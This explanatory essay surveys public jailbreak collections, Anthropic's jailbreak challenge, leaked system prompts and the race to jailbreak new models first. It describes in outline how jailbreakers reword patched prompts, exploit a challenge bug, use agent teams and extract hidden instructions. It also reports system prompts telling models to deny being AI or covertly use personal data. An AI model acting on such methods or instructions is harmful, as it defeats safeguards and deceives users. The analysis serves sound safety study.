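The Express Tribune describes FlowGPT as a marketplace for AI apps, founded by Jay Dang, who had dropped out of a computer science degree at Berkeley, and Lifan Wang, a former engineering manager at Amazon. People who built apps there could earn tips. The site wasn't set up for jailbreakers. Shen and colleagues collected 8,754 prompts from it, covering the period up to December 2023, and users had tagged fewer than 5% of them as jailbreaks.

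Uploaders had to choose the model each prompt was for. About 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% for GPT-4. The Express Tribune reported that each app's page showed its creation date, its number of uses and which model to use. An old date was a useful warning against relying on a high count, since most of those uses might have come before a patch.

The larger change was in how people used a jailbreak. Visitors to Jailbreak Chat had to copy a prompt into ChatGPT and add a question. FlowGPT let creators attach the prompt to a model and give the result a name, a picture and a greeting, so visitors only had to start typing. Shen and colleagues described this as a kind of service that people increasingly promoted on forums and chat servers.

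In May 2024, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) searched FlowGPT for chatbots tagged "NSFW" (not safe for work) for their paper *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*. They kept 376 that had each had at least 1,000 conversations; the average was about 70,000 conversations per chatbot. Nearly three-quarters played characters, many of them from games, anime or fan fiction. A small group were "DAN" bots, although the paper gives their number as 15 in one place and 21 in another. One had "DAN V13" in its name, which suggests that people were still numbering versions. Because the sample included only adult chatbots, we can't use it to estimate how common DAN bots were on the site as a whole.

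Visitors could read reviews of a bot and conversations that other people had made public. The conversations were better evidence than votes because they showed the bot's actual answers. But FlowGPT did not display the prompts behind the bots, so Li and colleagues couldn't see them. This also made it much harder for strangers to repair a broken prompt the way Reddit users had repaired DAN. If a bot started refusing, its users had to wait for its creator to fix it or find another bot.

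### L1B3RT4S

Pliny alone decides what goes into his GitHub repository, L1B3RT4S. The name is "libertas", Latin for liberty, with numbers replacing some letters. The prompts are sorted by company, so someone who wants to jailbreak Claude looks under Anthropic. GitHub users can show approval by starring a repository, but a star applies to the whole repository, so it doesn't help visitors work out which prompts still work.

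Pliny's prompts have a recognisable style. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), Pliny said that some of the prompts were useful for more than jailbreaking, and that many contained a decorative "divider", a string of symbols that is partly a signature. Pliny also said that designing such prompts was 99% intuition. A reader who copies one may not learn from it why each part is there.

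In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat that, to Pliny's knowledge, none of these jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. When people complained that one had stopped working, Pliny said, a few more tries or a couple of changed words would get it working again. The same article reported that OpenAI had patched Pliny's GPT-4o prompt. Both statements could be true, because rewording can get around a patch. Pliny would know which words to change, but a newcomer who pasted in the published version would get a refusal.

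### Datasets, testing tools and training

Researchers have used the collections. Shen and colleagues took prompts from Jailbreak Chat, FlowGPT and AIPRM, a browser extension with about a million users, and put them in a public dataset with the posters' identities removed. They did not contact the posters. Piet and colleagues used this data for their jailbreak detector, so a prompt written to jailbreak ChatGPT could help block similar prompts.

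Some testing tools also draw on public prompts. A package released in June 2026 on PyPI (2026), a public library of Python software, collects new jailbreaks from more than 15 open web sources and tries them on the user's own model. This is one person's project, so it does not show that companies do the same. SpecterOps' *Jailbreaker* (2026), a testing tool from a security firm, is meant to save testers from "a mess of copied prompts, spreadsheets, screenshots". Professional testers evidently copy prompts, but SpecterOps doesn't name any public collection as their source.

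John V, who helps run the BASI server, told Latent Space that several AI security startups "actively scrape" it to build their products. He did not name them, and his claim is unconfirmed, though plausible given how open BASI is.

It is hardest to establish whether companies used the prompts to train the chatbots themselves. Albert said he knew "for a fact" that OpenAI was looking at Jailbreak Chat and using ideas from it to adjust its models. He gave no evidence, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. The company was aware of his work, however. Its president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts in March 2023 and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason for releasing models to the public.

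Pliny believes that AI companies train their models to refuse the prompts in L1B3RT4S. As evidence, Pliny mentioned that the divider had turned up in WhatsApp messages on unrelated subjects. The Latent Space show notes state as fact that the divider is embedded in models' weights. If the divider does appear unprompted, the model has probably seen it many times. But developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, and Pliny's prompts are all over GitHub and X. A model could have picked up the divider there without anyone choosing to train it on the repository.

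Anthropic has come closest to confirming this kind of reuse. In February 2025 it introduced new input and output filters for Claude. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes training them on artificial examples, some of which the company had rewritten "in the style of known jailbreaks". The paper does not identify those jailbreaks or their source.

### The dispute over Anthropic's challenge

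Jailbreakers were complaining about unpaid work well before 2025. In April 2023, OpenAI announced rewards for people who reported security flaws, but it excluded jailbreaks. Albert said he wasn't jailbreaking for money, but he wondered whether the company wanted people "to just do this work for free".

The argument became much more public when Anthropic tested its new filters. From 3 to 10 February 2025, it invited anyone to try to find a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that would get Claude to give detailed answers to all eight of its questions about chemical weapons.

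Pliny told Latent Space that an altered version of an old prompt worked for roughly four levels before the website failed to show the next question. Pliny then resubmitted the previous answer, kept pressing the button and reached the final screen. VentureBeat reported the bug on the day of the launch. By Pliny's account, Anthropic fixed it, announced that it had no record of a winner yet and invited people to keep trying, so Pliny had to start again from the first question.

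Pliny asked what jailbreakers would get out of the challenge, and whether Anthropic would publish the data it was "farming from the community for free". On 5 February the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Pliny had expected an offer of money but still refused to take part unless Anthropic published the data.

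Anthropic counted 339 jailbreakers who did take part, and they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, passed every level, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, more than it had promised. That averages about $15 per hour across all participants, though nearly all of them received nothing.

In practice, Anthropic responded to Pliny by paying the winners and keeping the prompts private. In its report on the challenge, Anthropic thanked the participants for "invaluable data" and promised to use the findings in future versions of the filters, but it didn't discuss publishing the data or give a reason for withholding it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) presents an improved system that costs much less to run and refuses fewer requests. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic trained this system on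 prompts from the challenge.

Publishing the successful chats would be risky because they contain detailed answers about chemical weapons. Anthropic could remove the answers, but the prompts might still help someone attack another company's model. Pliny has said that a delay before publication, like the one planned for RedTeam Arena's data, would be acceptable.

The participants still had their own prompts, although Anthropic asked them to follow its disclosure policy. Only the company had the full set, including the hundreds of thousands of failed chats that researchers would need to work out which methods the filters stop. Researchers outside Anthropic would also need the full set to check how often the automated judge was wrong about whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic found that 0.26% of the judge's decisions would have been different if it had run the judge again, whereas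 Pliny remembered many wrong decisions in both directions.

HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition, included a set of Pliny's challenges on condition that the data would be public, and Pliny said it was released as agreed. Pliny and John V also lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers who do paid testing. According to the podcast's show notes, the group's principle is that it isn't interested in work if it can't publish the data. John V was less strict in the interview, saying, "We're open source up until we can't be." He said the group pushes for publication but will test a company's newest technology in secret if the alternative is not testing it.

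### The case for and against open collections

In *Report #5*, an issue of his newsletter, Albert (2023) argued that 1,000 people writing jailbreaks would discover many more methods than 10 researchers in a lab. He thought it was better to find the weaknesses while models were still fairly limited. He had not warned OpenAI before publishing, partly because he thought it already knew about many of the weaknesses. Vaibhav Kumar, a student whose idea Albert had developed into a GPT-4 jailbreak, had tried to contact the company weeks earlier. Albert made an exception for flaws that exposed users' private data, which he said people should always report confidentially.

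Albert's work with Kumar is a fair example of what openness can do. Kumar had an idea that worked for one specific prompt on Bing. Albert saw it, also read a paper on a similar trick, and combined the two into something more general. Beginners benefit too. Pliny said people had come back to thank the BASI server for teaching them to jailbreak. A public collection also gives defenders free attacks to test against, which matters most to small companies that can't afford red teamers.

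Public collections are risky because copying a prompt takes seconds, while fixing the weakness behind it can take months. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for over 240 days. Albert said he was in the "sunlight's the best disinfectant" camp, but eight months of public exposure had not led to a fix for this prompt. During that time anyone could have used it, including people who couldn't have written it themselves.

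How much harm this did depends on what the chatbots could tell people. Albert believed in 2023 that a determined person could find most of the same information elsewhere online, and he expected to be more careful about publishing as models improved. Better defences have also made old prompts less useful. Before its public challenge, Anthropic had asked 183 people to attack an earlier version of the filters, and none found a universal jailbreak. VentureBeat noted that the attacks that had some success did not include well-known methods such as "God-Mode" prompts. An old prompt probably has little chance of working against a system like that today, but it could still work on a less protected model.

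Publishing after a delay therefore seems a reasonable compromise for most jailbreaks. It keeps much of the benefit for researchers and beginners, and gives the company time to respond. It works less well if the company patches only the exact wording, since readers can then change a couple of words, as Pliny does.

### Keeping a prompt secret

Some jailbreakers do not want to help defenders. A patch is a nuisance to someone who uses a prompt every day, and publicity makes a patch more likely. For this reason, the Discord users who shared the "Anarchy" prompts, which ask for unethical answers, wanted to keep them off public platforms.

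Their secrecy may have helped the prompts last, but Shen and colleagues' data doesn't show that they lasted unusually long. People shared them for 159 days, from April to September 2023, about seven weeks less than the average for the larger clusters. The comparison is rough because people can keep using a prompt privately long after it was last posted.

Groups also have difficulty keeping prompts secret. Shen and colleagues found 22 accounts that had posted Anarchy prompts, and any member of the servers where the prompts appeared could copy them without telling anyone. The researchers copied the prompts for their own collection in this way.

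## Leaked system prompts and the demand for openness

Jailbreakers publish companies' prompts as well as their own. Users can often get a chatbot to repeat its hidden system prompt. Since early 2023 they have posted hundreds of these prompts, and some users argue that companies should have published them in the first place.

People prize system prompts because in them a company tells its model in plain words what to do, what to hide and sometimes whose interests to favour. Nobody can read these intentions in the model's parameters. The prompt can also explain a sudden change in a chatbot's behaviour, since a company can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model.

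People who read leaked system prompts looking for secrets will mostly find routine instructions. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) sorted the contents of 407 system prompts, nearly all of them leaked or reconstructed. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures, such as how to search the web or edit a file, and about 5% dealt with safety. Among the lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 concerned tools and 56 concerned harmful content. The sorting program classified only 35 of 48 test passages correctly, so these figures are rough, but the gap between tools and safety is wide.

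### Sydney

On Tuesday 7 February 2023, Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The leak that made system prompts famous came the next day. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got the chatbot to display its instructions. Under these, the chatbot had the code name "Sydney" but was not to disclose it, or to tell jokes that could hurt a group of people. Willison (2023) picked out a rule against writing jokes, poems or tweets for influential politicians, and another requiring Sydney to refuse to reveal its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

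At first, nobody outside the companies could be sure that the text was real. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that it might be invented or out of date. Liu agreed that a date in the text looked odd, but said the bot kept reciting similar text. This was evidence that the text was real, because a chatbot that invents an answer will usually invent a different one next time.

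On Thursday another student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same list by a different method. This was much better evidence that the list was accurate, but it wasn't conclusive, since Liu's text was already online and Bing could search the web. By Friday Liu's original method no longer worked. He told Ars Technica he doubted Microsoft had done more than slightly adjust a filter, and he soon got the instructions again another way. The apparent patch suggested that Microsoft wanted to stop people from reading the text, but a company might do that even if the text were inaccurate.

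On 14 February, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed that the rules were genuine. The Verge's *These are Microsoft’s Bing AI secret rules* described the company as happy to explain where they came from. Roulston called the rules "part of an evolving list of controls", as BGR also reported, so they could still change. Sydney was the internal code name of an earlier chat project, and the chatbot had already been revealing it. In conversations that users posted to Reddit, it often said it was Sydney when asked about its origins.

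Wording from the leaked prompt was still in use later. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) cites a Microsoft workshop for developers that recommends having a chatbot decline to reveal its instructions because they are "confidential and permanent".

### The collections

Pliny keeps leaked system prompts in a repository called CL4R1T4S (from "claritas", Latin for clarity), separate from the jailbreaks in L1B3RT4S. It covers the major chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the search service Perplexity, and coding tools such as Cursor, Devin and Replit. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the repository to 4 March 2025 and counted 1,346 stars on 24 April. Meshkore's *CL4R1T4S* (2026) listed 14,140 in May 2026, while an undated profile, beam's *elder-plinius/CL4R1T4S*, gives about 26,000. The repository has clearly found an audience, though its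 current star count is uncertain.

Other collections are larger. Patsakis and colleagues downloaded four of them between 17 June and 11 July 2026. CL4R1T4S had 66 files. After setting aside files that were not prompts, the researchers took 231 from Ásgeir Thor Johnson's system_prompts_leaks, 112 from Lucas Valbuena's collection, which concentrates on AI tools, and 30 from Guy Barel's. The merged set covered 62 companies and included leaked instructions for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The collections were still online that summer, so any takedown requests companies may have sent to GitHub had not succeeded.

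On the front page of *CL4R1T4S*, Pliny (2025) explained why to keep such a collection: "In order to trust the output, one must understand the input." Pliny argued that hidden instructions can affect what the public believes because more and more people rely on AI for information. In Pliny's view, someone who doesn't know a chatbot's system prompt is talking to "a shadow-puppet" instead of a neutral intelligence.

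The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a company could publish its entire system prompt and still have a heavily slanted chatbot. Safety training also teaches a model what to refuse and how to talk about politics, and none of that has to appear in the prompt.

Pliny asks contributors for the model's name and version, the extraction date if known, and optional notes, but not for a second extraction or any other evidence that the text is genuine. ghtrends' *A prompt archive with live prompt-injection risk* warns that the front page includes text intended to change the behaviour of any AI model that reads it. This is a fairly typical joke among jailbreakers.

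### Checking a leak

A language model can easily write a convincing system prompt that no company ever used. Companies rarely confirm a leak as openly as Microsoft did, so collectors need other ways to check whether a prompt is real.

The people who maintain the collections told Lin, Zhu and colleagues (*AISPA*, 2026) that they extract a prompt several times in separate chats, compare the results, and consider whether the text is consistent and makes sense for the product. This should catch most text that the model made up, but it could miss parts of an older leaked prompt that was in the model's training data and that the model repeats every time.

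Lin and colleagues then looked for second copies. They had 88 prompts from six collections, and for 50 of them they found a prompt for the same product in another collection. They measured the overlap between two copies like this:

overlap = 2 × matching characters / (length of one copy + length of the other)

Identical texts score 1. Of the 50 prompts, 22 scored above 0.7 and eight were nearly identical to another copy. But a low score doesn't show that a prompt is fake. One copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had 102,000 characters and another had 237,000, because the second included full technical descriptions of the model's tools. Even if the longer copy contained every character of the shorter one, the score would be only about 0.6, or 2 × 102 / (102 + 237).

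High scores are also weak evidence that a prompt is authentic if one collector copied the file from another. Lin and colleagues treat a close match between collections as confirmation that nobody fabricated the prompt, but two copies are independent evidence only if two people extracted them.

Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude, which allows a firmer comparison. Patsakis and colleagues compared five of them with the leaked versions. They divided each official prompt into overlapping runs of five words and calculated the percentage that appeared word for word in the leak. For example, an official prompt reading "Claude answers in plain short sentences" would contain two runs, one starting at "Claude" and one at "answers". If the leak had "paragraphs" instead of "sentences", only the first run would match, and the result would be 50%.

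| Claude model | Words in official prompt | Words in leaked prompt | Official text found in leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

Whoever posted the leaked Opus 4.8 prompt must have had nearly all of the official wording, which a model is very unlikely to have produced by chance. But the official prompt is so much shorter that even a perfect match would confirm only about 13% of the leaked file. A forger could also have copied the official part from Anthropic's website and made up the rest. To trust the other 21,000 words, a reader would want separate extractions by people who had not seen each other's results. The leaked prompt for Sonnet 4.6 is harder to judge, because it might come from a different date or be a loose reconstruction.

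Even genuine leaks are a poor record of how a product changes. In Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models, an average of 1,319 words were added or removed between releases. In the Claude prompts on CL4R1T4S, the average was 15,049. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the larger figure to the leaks rather than to Anthropic rewriting its instructions on that scale. If one contributor captures the tool descriptions and the next doesn't, the company will seem to have deleted thousands of words.

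### Whether users have a right to read them

The best argument for openness is that some instructions work against users, who could use a product for months without finding out. Lin and colleagues had three experts review the 88 prompts and counted an instruction as "problematic" only if all three agreed. By that standard, 34 products had at least one problematic instruction. One company told its model, "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another told its model to work a user's personal information into its answers without revealing that it was doing so.

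Not all of the 34 are so sinister. Many of the problematic instructions told coding tools and other agents to carry out a plan without asking the user first. One told a tool to assume that a command had worked if the expected result didn't appear. That is bad practice, but it looks more like a shortcut than a deception. The sample also includes only prompts that people managed to extract and thought worth sharing, so 34 out of 88 is not a reliable estimate for AI products in general.

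System prompts can also matter in court. Lin and colleagues describe a case in Shanghai in which two developers went to prison after rewriting the system prompts of an AI companion app to get around its ethical limits and produce prohibited content for profit.

Users seem to want access to system prompts, though some only in certain situations. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people, and 67.9% said they definitely wanted some form of transparency about system prompts. Another 21.1% said it depended on the situation, such as whether the chatbot was giving legal or medical advice. Lin and colleagues combine the two groups when they write that nearly 90% of users "demand" greater transparency, which makes users sound more unanimous than they were. Not all participants wanted to read the full prompt. When they chose what a company should show them, the complete prompt got 27% of the choices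 and a summary got 22.8%.

Of the same people, 72.5% accepted security risks as a valid general argument against openness, but far fewer were worried about protecting companies' brands. One participant could see that transparency might be a problem for an AI company, "but that is no concern of mine".

As Neumann and colleagues summarise, a company may want to keep its system prompt secret to protect its methods from competitors, make prompt injection harder, and stop users from working out how to get around its safety rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce* reported in 2024 that companies typically treated system prompts as trade secrets.

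A well-written prompt can be useful to a competitor. Patsakis and colleagues found that half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's CodeBuddy also appeared in the prompt for Cline, another coding assistant. The sentence that gives each assistant's identity was identical except for the name. But Cline is open source, so nobody needed a leak to copy its prompt. The prompts for two browser assistants, one from Anthropic and one from Perplexity, also had a 40% overlap. The texts alone can't show whether either company borrowed from the other or both followed the same conventions.

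The security argument is stronger in principle, because an attacker who has read the rules knows what to work around. *Prompt leaking* (2026), an article in Jornal 24 Horas, reports that OWASP, a software security foundation, included prompt leaks in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for generative AI applications. The article also warns that a leak can sometimes expose passwords or customers' data. Patsakis and colleagues ran an automated check for such secrets on all 407 prompts. It flagged four, but the researchers read those and found no real credentials. This is reassuring about well-known products but provides little evidence about chatbots that small businesses build quickly.

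Secrecy has not worked very well. Of the 62 companies, 35 had at least one defence against prompt injection in the prompts that the researchers examined for this, and most of those relied solely on telling the model not to disclose its instructions. The researchers found those instructions in public collections. A company that depends on nobody seeing its prompt has a problem even if it doesn't publish the prompt itself.

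### What companies publish

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts on 26 August 2024. Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the first batch covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that the company promised to keep the published prompts up to date. The Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell had already explained an earlier Claude prompt in public that March.

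Alex Albert, who had run Jailbreak Chat before he joined Anthropic, announced the change on X. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* noted that he gave no reason for the decision, so it is unclear whether his jailbreaking background influenced it. The Decoder attributed the decision to a wish for more transparency. Leaks had made secrecy less valuable, since people were likely to extract the prompts anyway, but there is no direct evidence that the leaks persuaded Anthropic.

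Albert said the published prompts applied to Claude's website and mobile apps. They do not affect the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. If the leaks are accurate, Anthropic also leaves out most of what Claude receives on its own apps. In the five pairs of official and leaked prompts that Patsakis and colleagues compared, the leaked prompts were on average about 17,000 words longer, and most of the extra text concerned tools. Safety made up 34.5% of the official prompts but only 8.9% of the leaked ones. Anthropic may consider the tool instructions too long or too technical to publish, but someone who reads only the official version will overestimate how much of the prompt is about safety.

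xAI's decision came after two embarrassments. In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI already left these instructions open for users to inspect. Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, confirmed that the instruction was real and blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone. xAI removed it once users had pointed it out.

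On 14 May somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to people on X, and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called the change unauthorised. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review and comment on every change. At the time, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies with public system prompts, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a report in The Verge. It is fairly clear that xAI was trying to regain users' trust after its bot had misbehaved in public, and that a leak had little to do with the decision.

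That July, Grok posted hate speech, and the public record let Neumann and colleagues follow xAI's edits to the system prompt day by day. On 9 July the company deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a milder version, which allowed such answers without encouraging them. On 15 July it told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. With only leaks to go on, outsiders would have had trouble dating these changes or knowing whether they had missed one.

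A published prompt may not match the one the chatbot is using. If an employee secretly changes the live prompt, the copy on GitHub may stay the same, and users will discover the difference only by extracting the live text. A company can also publish only some of its prompts. Lin and colleagues cite reports from August 2025 about exposed prompts for Grok's optional personas, including a "crazy conspiracist" who believes that a secret global cabal controls the world. xAI had presumably left these prompts out of its public files, since somebody had to expose them. People therefore have a reason to keep extracting prompts even from companies that publish them.

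As a compromise, Lin and colleagues propose that developers show their system prompts to independent auditors before releasing a product. The auditors would check the prompts for manipulation, conflicts of interest and missing safeguards, and the public would learn whether the product had passed but would not see the prompts. This would address the companies' worries about competitors and attackers. It would probably not satisfy Pliny, since users would have to trust the auditor as well as the company. The audits would also have to cover later edits. xAI changed Grok's instructions on three separate days in one week of July 2025, so a certificate issued at the start of that week would have been out of date by the end.

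## Status from being first to break a new model

A jailbreak or leaked system prompt gets the most attention in the first hours after a company releases a model, before anyone else has one to show, so the best-known jailbreakers race to be first at each launch. Nobody is responsible for checking their claims, and most of the audience sees only a screenshot, so a jailbreaker can become famous for an unverified claim.

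### How a launch becomes a race

A company that releases a new model creates most of the conditions for a race to break it. Its public announcement sets a start time, and its description of the new safeguards gives jailbreakers something to beat. Journalists and customers are already looking for news about the model, and anyone with an account on X can claim to have broken it.

Jailbreakers have no agreed standard for what counts as breaking a model, so several people can claim to be first. One might get the model to swear, another might extract its system prompt, and a third might get it to discuss weapons. When Pliny jailbroke GPT-4o about four hours after its launch in May 2024, the result was fairly mild. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, the jailbroken model would write explicit song lyrics and attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray.

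The public race also starts late, because companies have people attack their models before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes internal and external jailbreak testing, after which the company fixed what the testers had found. Some of those testers probably broke the model before its launch, but they would have had little freedom to boast about it. The first person to claim a jailbreak publicly therefore wins the race on X, even if someone else succeeded earlier.

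### Pliny's announcements

Pliny announces jailbreaks in a fixed format. One line pairs the company's name with "PWNED", gamer and hacker slang for thoroughly beaten, and another pairs the model's name with "LIBERATED". Screenshots follow, and the post ends with a sign-off.

Pliny's posts present the company as having lost and the model as having supposedly gained its freedom, as DAN had. The screenshots offered as evidence tend to show subjects that any reader knows a chatbot should refuse, so nobody needs technical knowledge to see that something has gone wrong. Pliny then signs off like a player at the end of a match.

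Pliny's posts also take the same form every time, so followers recognise each new one immediately and can add it to a record of wins. They can't see how many attempts failed, or whether Pliny gave up on a model, because a jailbreaker has no reason to announce that.

A record like this is particularly useful to someone who works under a pseudonym, as Pliny does. Anyone can look up Pliny's old posts, whereas citing a degree or a former employer would give away clues to Pliny's identity. The profile on mythos.one, a minor source, says the pseudonym comes from the Roman writer Pliny the Elder and that the jailbreaker has no formal training in computer science. When Pliny and John V appeared on the Latent Space podcast in December 2025, the producers altered their voices.

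### The claim about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before launch. A new public model with such strong safeguards was a very tempting target for jailbreakers.

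Pliny claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 on 10 June. According to Bansal in *Pliny the Liberator Claims Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak via Multi-Agent Prompting*, Pliny claimed to have extracted the system prompt and obtained answers about bioweapons and cyberattacks. Pliny also described having several AI agents work through the attempts, rather than one person rewording a request by hand.

Bansal was careful to write "claimed" and "allegedly", but others reported the break as fact. On 12 June, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) told Spanish-speaking readers that a cybersecurity researcher had breached the model's filters, and its headline mentioned manuals for cyberattacks and chemical processes. The security expert Bruce Schneier's blog did the same in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026).

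#### Which model answered?

Some onlookers wondered whether Fable 5 had written the answers. When its safeguards detected a sensitive subject, the system could switch the conversation to a weaker Anthropic model, and an answer from that model would not have been a break of Fable 5. Botcrawl, a small website that described the screenshots, reported that some appeared to show this switch, while other prompts seemed to have got past the safeguards.

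The onlookers had another reason to be suspicious. At launch, some of Fable 5's safeguards were invisible to users. After an outcry, Anthropic promised to make them visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff", in a statement to Wired that Willison quoted. Those safeguards covered requests about developing advanced language models, not weapons or hacking, so they aren't evidence that anything was hidden in Pliny's conversations. But they do explain why people no longer assumed they could learn everything from the name on the screen.

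Bansal reports that Anthropic disputed the jailbreak, arguing that the technique only coaxed the model into continuing a conversation and did not get past its main safety filters. In its own account, published on 30 June, Anthropic does not mention Pliny. It describes all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as minor and says nobody had found a universal one.

Anthropic and Pliny obviously had opposite interests in whether this conclusion was accepted. Pliny probably got some answers that Fable 5 would normally have refused, since the screenshots seem to include prompts that the system did not redirect. It is still unproven that any of those answers would have helped someone build a weapon or carry out an attack. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took it as obvious that experts can jailbreak anything "if they care enough". If that's right, the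 headlines made too much of one expert's success.

#### The suspension

On 12 June, two days after Pliny's post, Fable 5 became unavailable to everyone. The US government had put export controls on both new models, and Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

Anthropic attributes the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, not to Pliny. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Willison (2026) noted that the security expert Katie Moussouris had confirmed that the "jailbreak" was little more than a request to fix some code.

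Fable 5 came back online on 1 July. Poireault (2026) reported its return that morning in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, and Anthropic confirmed it in a note added to its announcement. Later posts claimed that Pliny jailbroke the model that day and that it went offline again as a result, but the announcement records only one suspension, from 12 June to 1 July. Pliny may well have jailbroken the model again on the day it returned, but the people who posted the story seem to have moved the real suspension to after the relaunch and credited Pliny with causing it.

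### What would settle a claim

A screenshot is weak evidence that the conversation it shows took place, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before capturing it. A link to the conversation on the company's website is better evidence, but even a genuine conversation doesn't show how often the method works, which model answered, or whether the answer was any good.

#### Repetition

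Suppose a jailbreak works once in every 20 attempts. Someone who tries it 100 times, with each attempt independent of the others, will almost certainly get at least one success:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

A jailbreak that works 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts, and one success is enough for a screenshot. A person might get bored long before the hundredth attempt, but a team of AI agents will keep trying. Readers who see only the screenshot can't tell whether the method works every time or 5% of the time.

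By the same arithmetic, a sceptic can wrongly dismiss a real jailbreak. If a prompt works 5% of the time, someone who tries it 10 times has a 60% chance of failing every time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). To settle whether a jailbreak works, somebody has to publish the number of attempts as well as the successes, and other people have to be able to repeat the test. Pliny's GPT-4o prompt was public, so anyone could test it in ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it.

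#### The model

Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't establish which model was jailbroken, because the chatbot can be wrong. The company's logs should record which model produced each reply, but outsiders can't read them. The company would have to confirm the model, or the jailbreaker would have to use a service that records the model's name with every answer.

Agents make it harder to tell what a model disclosed. According to Botcrawl, another model helped put together the pieces in the Fable 5 case. An assistant doing this can fill gaps from its own knowledge, so the final text might look like something Fable 5 disclosed even though part of it came from the other model.

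#### The answer

A model can confidently give instructions that would not work. DAN freely made up information, and most people would struggle to tell a false recipe for a poison from a real one. An expert could, but publishing the complete answer for experts to check would also give it to everyone else, so the public is least able to check the most alarming claims.

A correct answer may also be harmless. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably innocent so that it can be more confident of catching the dangerous ones. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets an answer to a blocked question may only have got one that falls within this margin, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets a specific dangerous behaviour out of the model, and a universal one gets a whole class of them.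 A screenshot of one answer rarely shows which of these has happened.

Unlike Pliny's screenshots, the Amazon report was examined closely. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but on this evidence, an attacker could have obtained the same results from a weaker model. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a large stake in the result, so an independent repetition would still be useful.

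Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools can do
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can get hold of the technique

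The severity rating doesn't depend on how soon after launch someone found the jailbreak. A jailbreaker could even raise the rating by posting the technique on X, since techniques that are widely available online score high on the last criterion.

### The models of November 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Pliny was quick again, publishing the model's system prompt in a post. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to the post. The prompt is 950,000 characters long, four times the length of the longer leaked prompt for Opus 4.6.

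The web addresses of the posts show how long it took. X gives every post a number that includes the time of posting. Subtracting the number of one of Anthropic's launch posts from the number of Pliny's, then dividing by 4,194,304 (2^22), gives the gap in milliseconds:

33,417,932,828,793 / 4,194,304 ≈ 7,967,000

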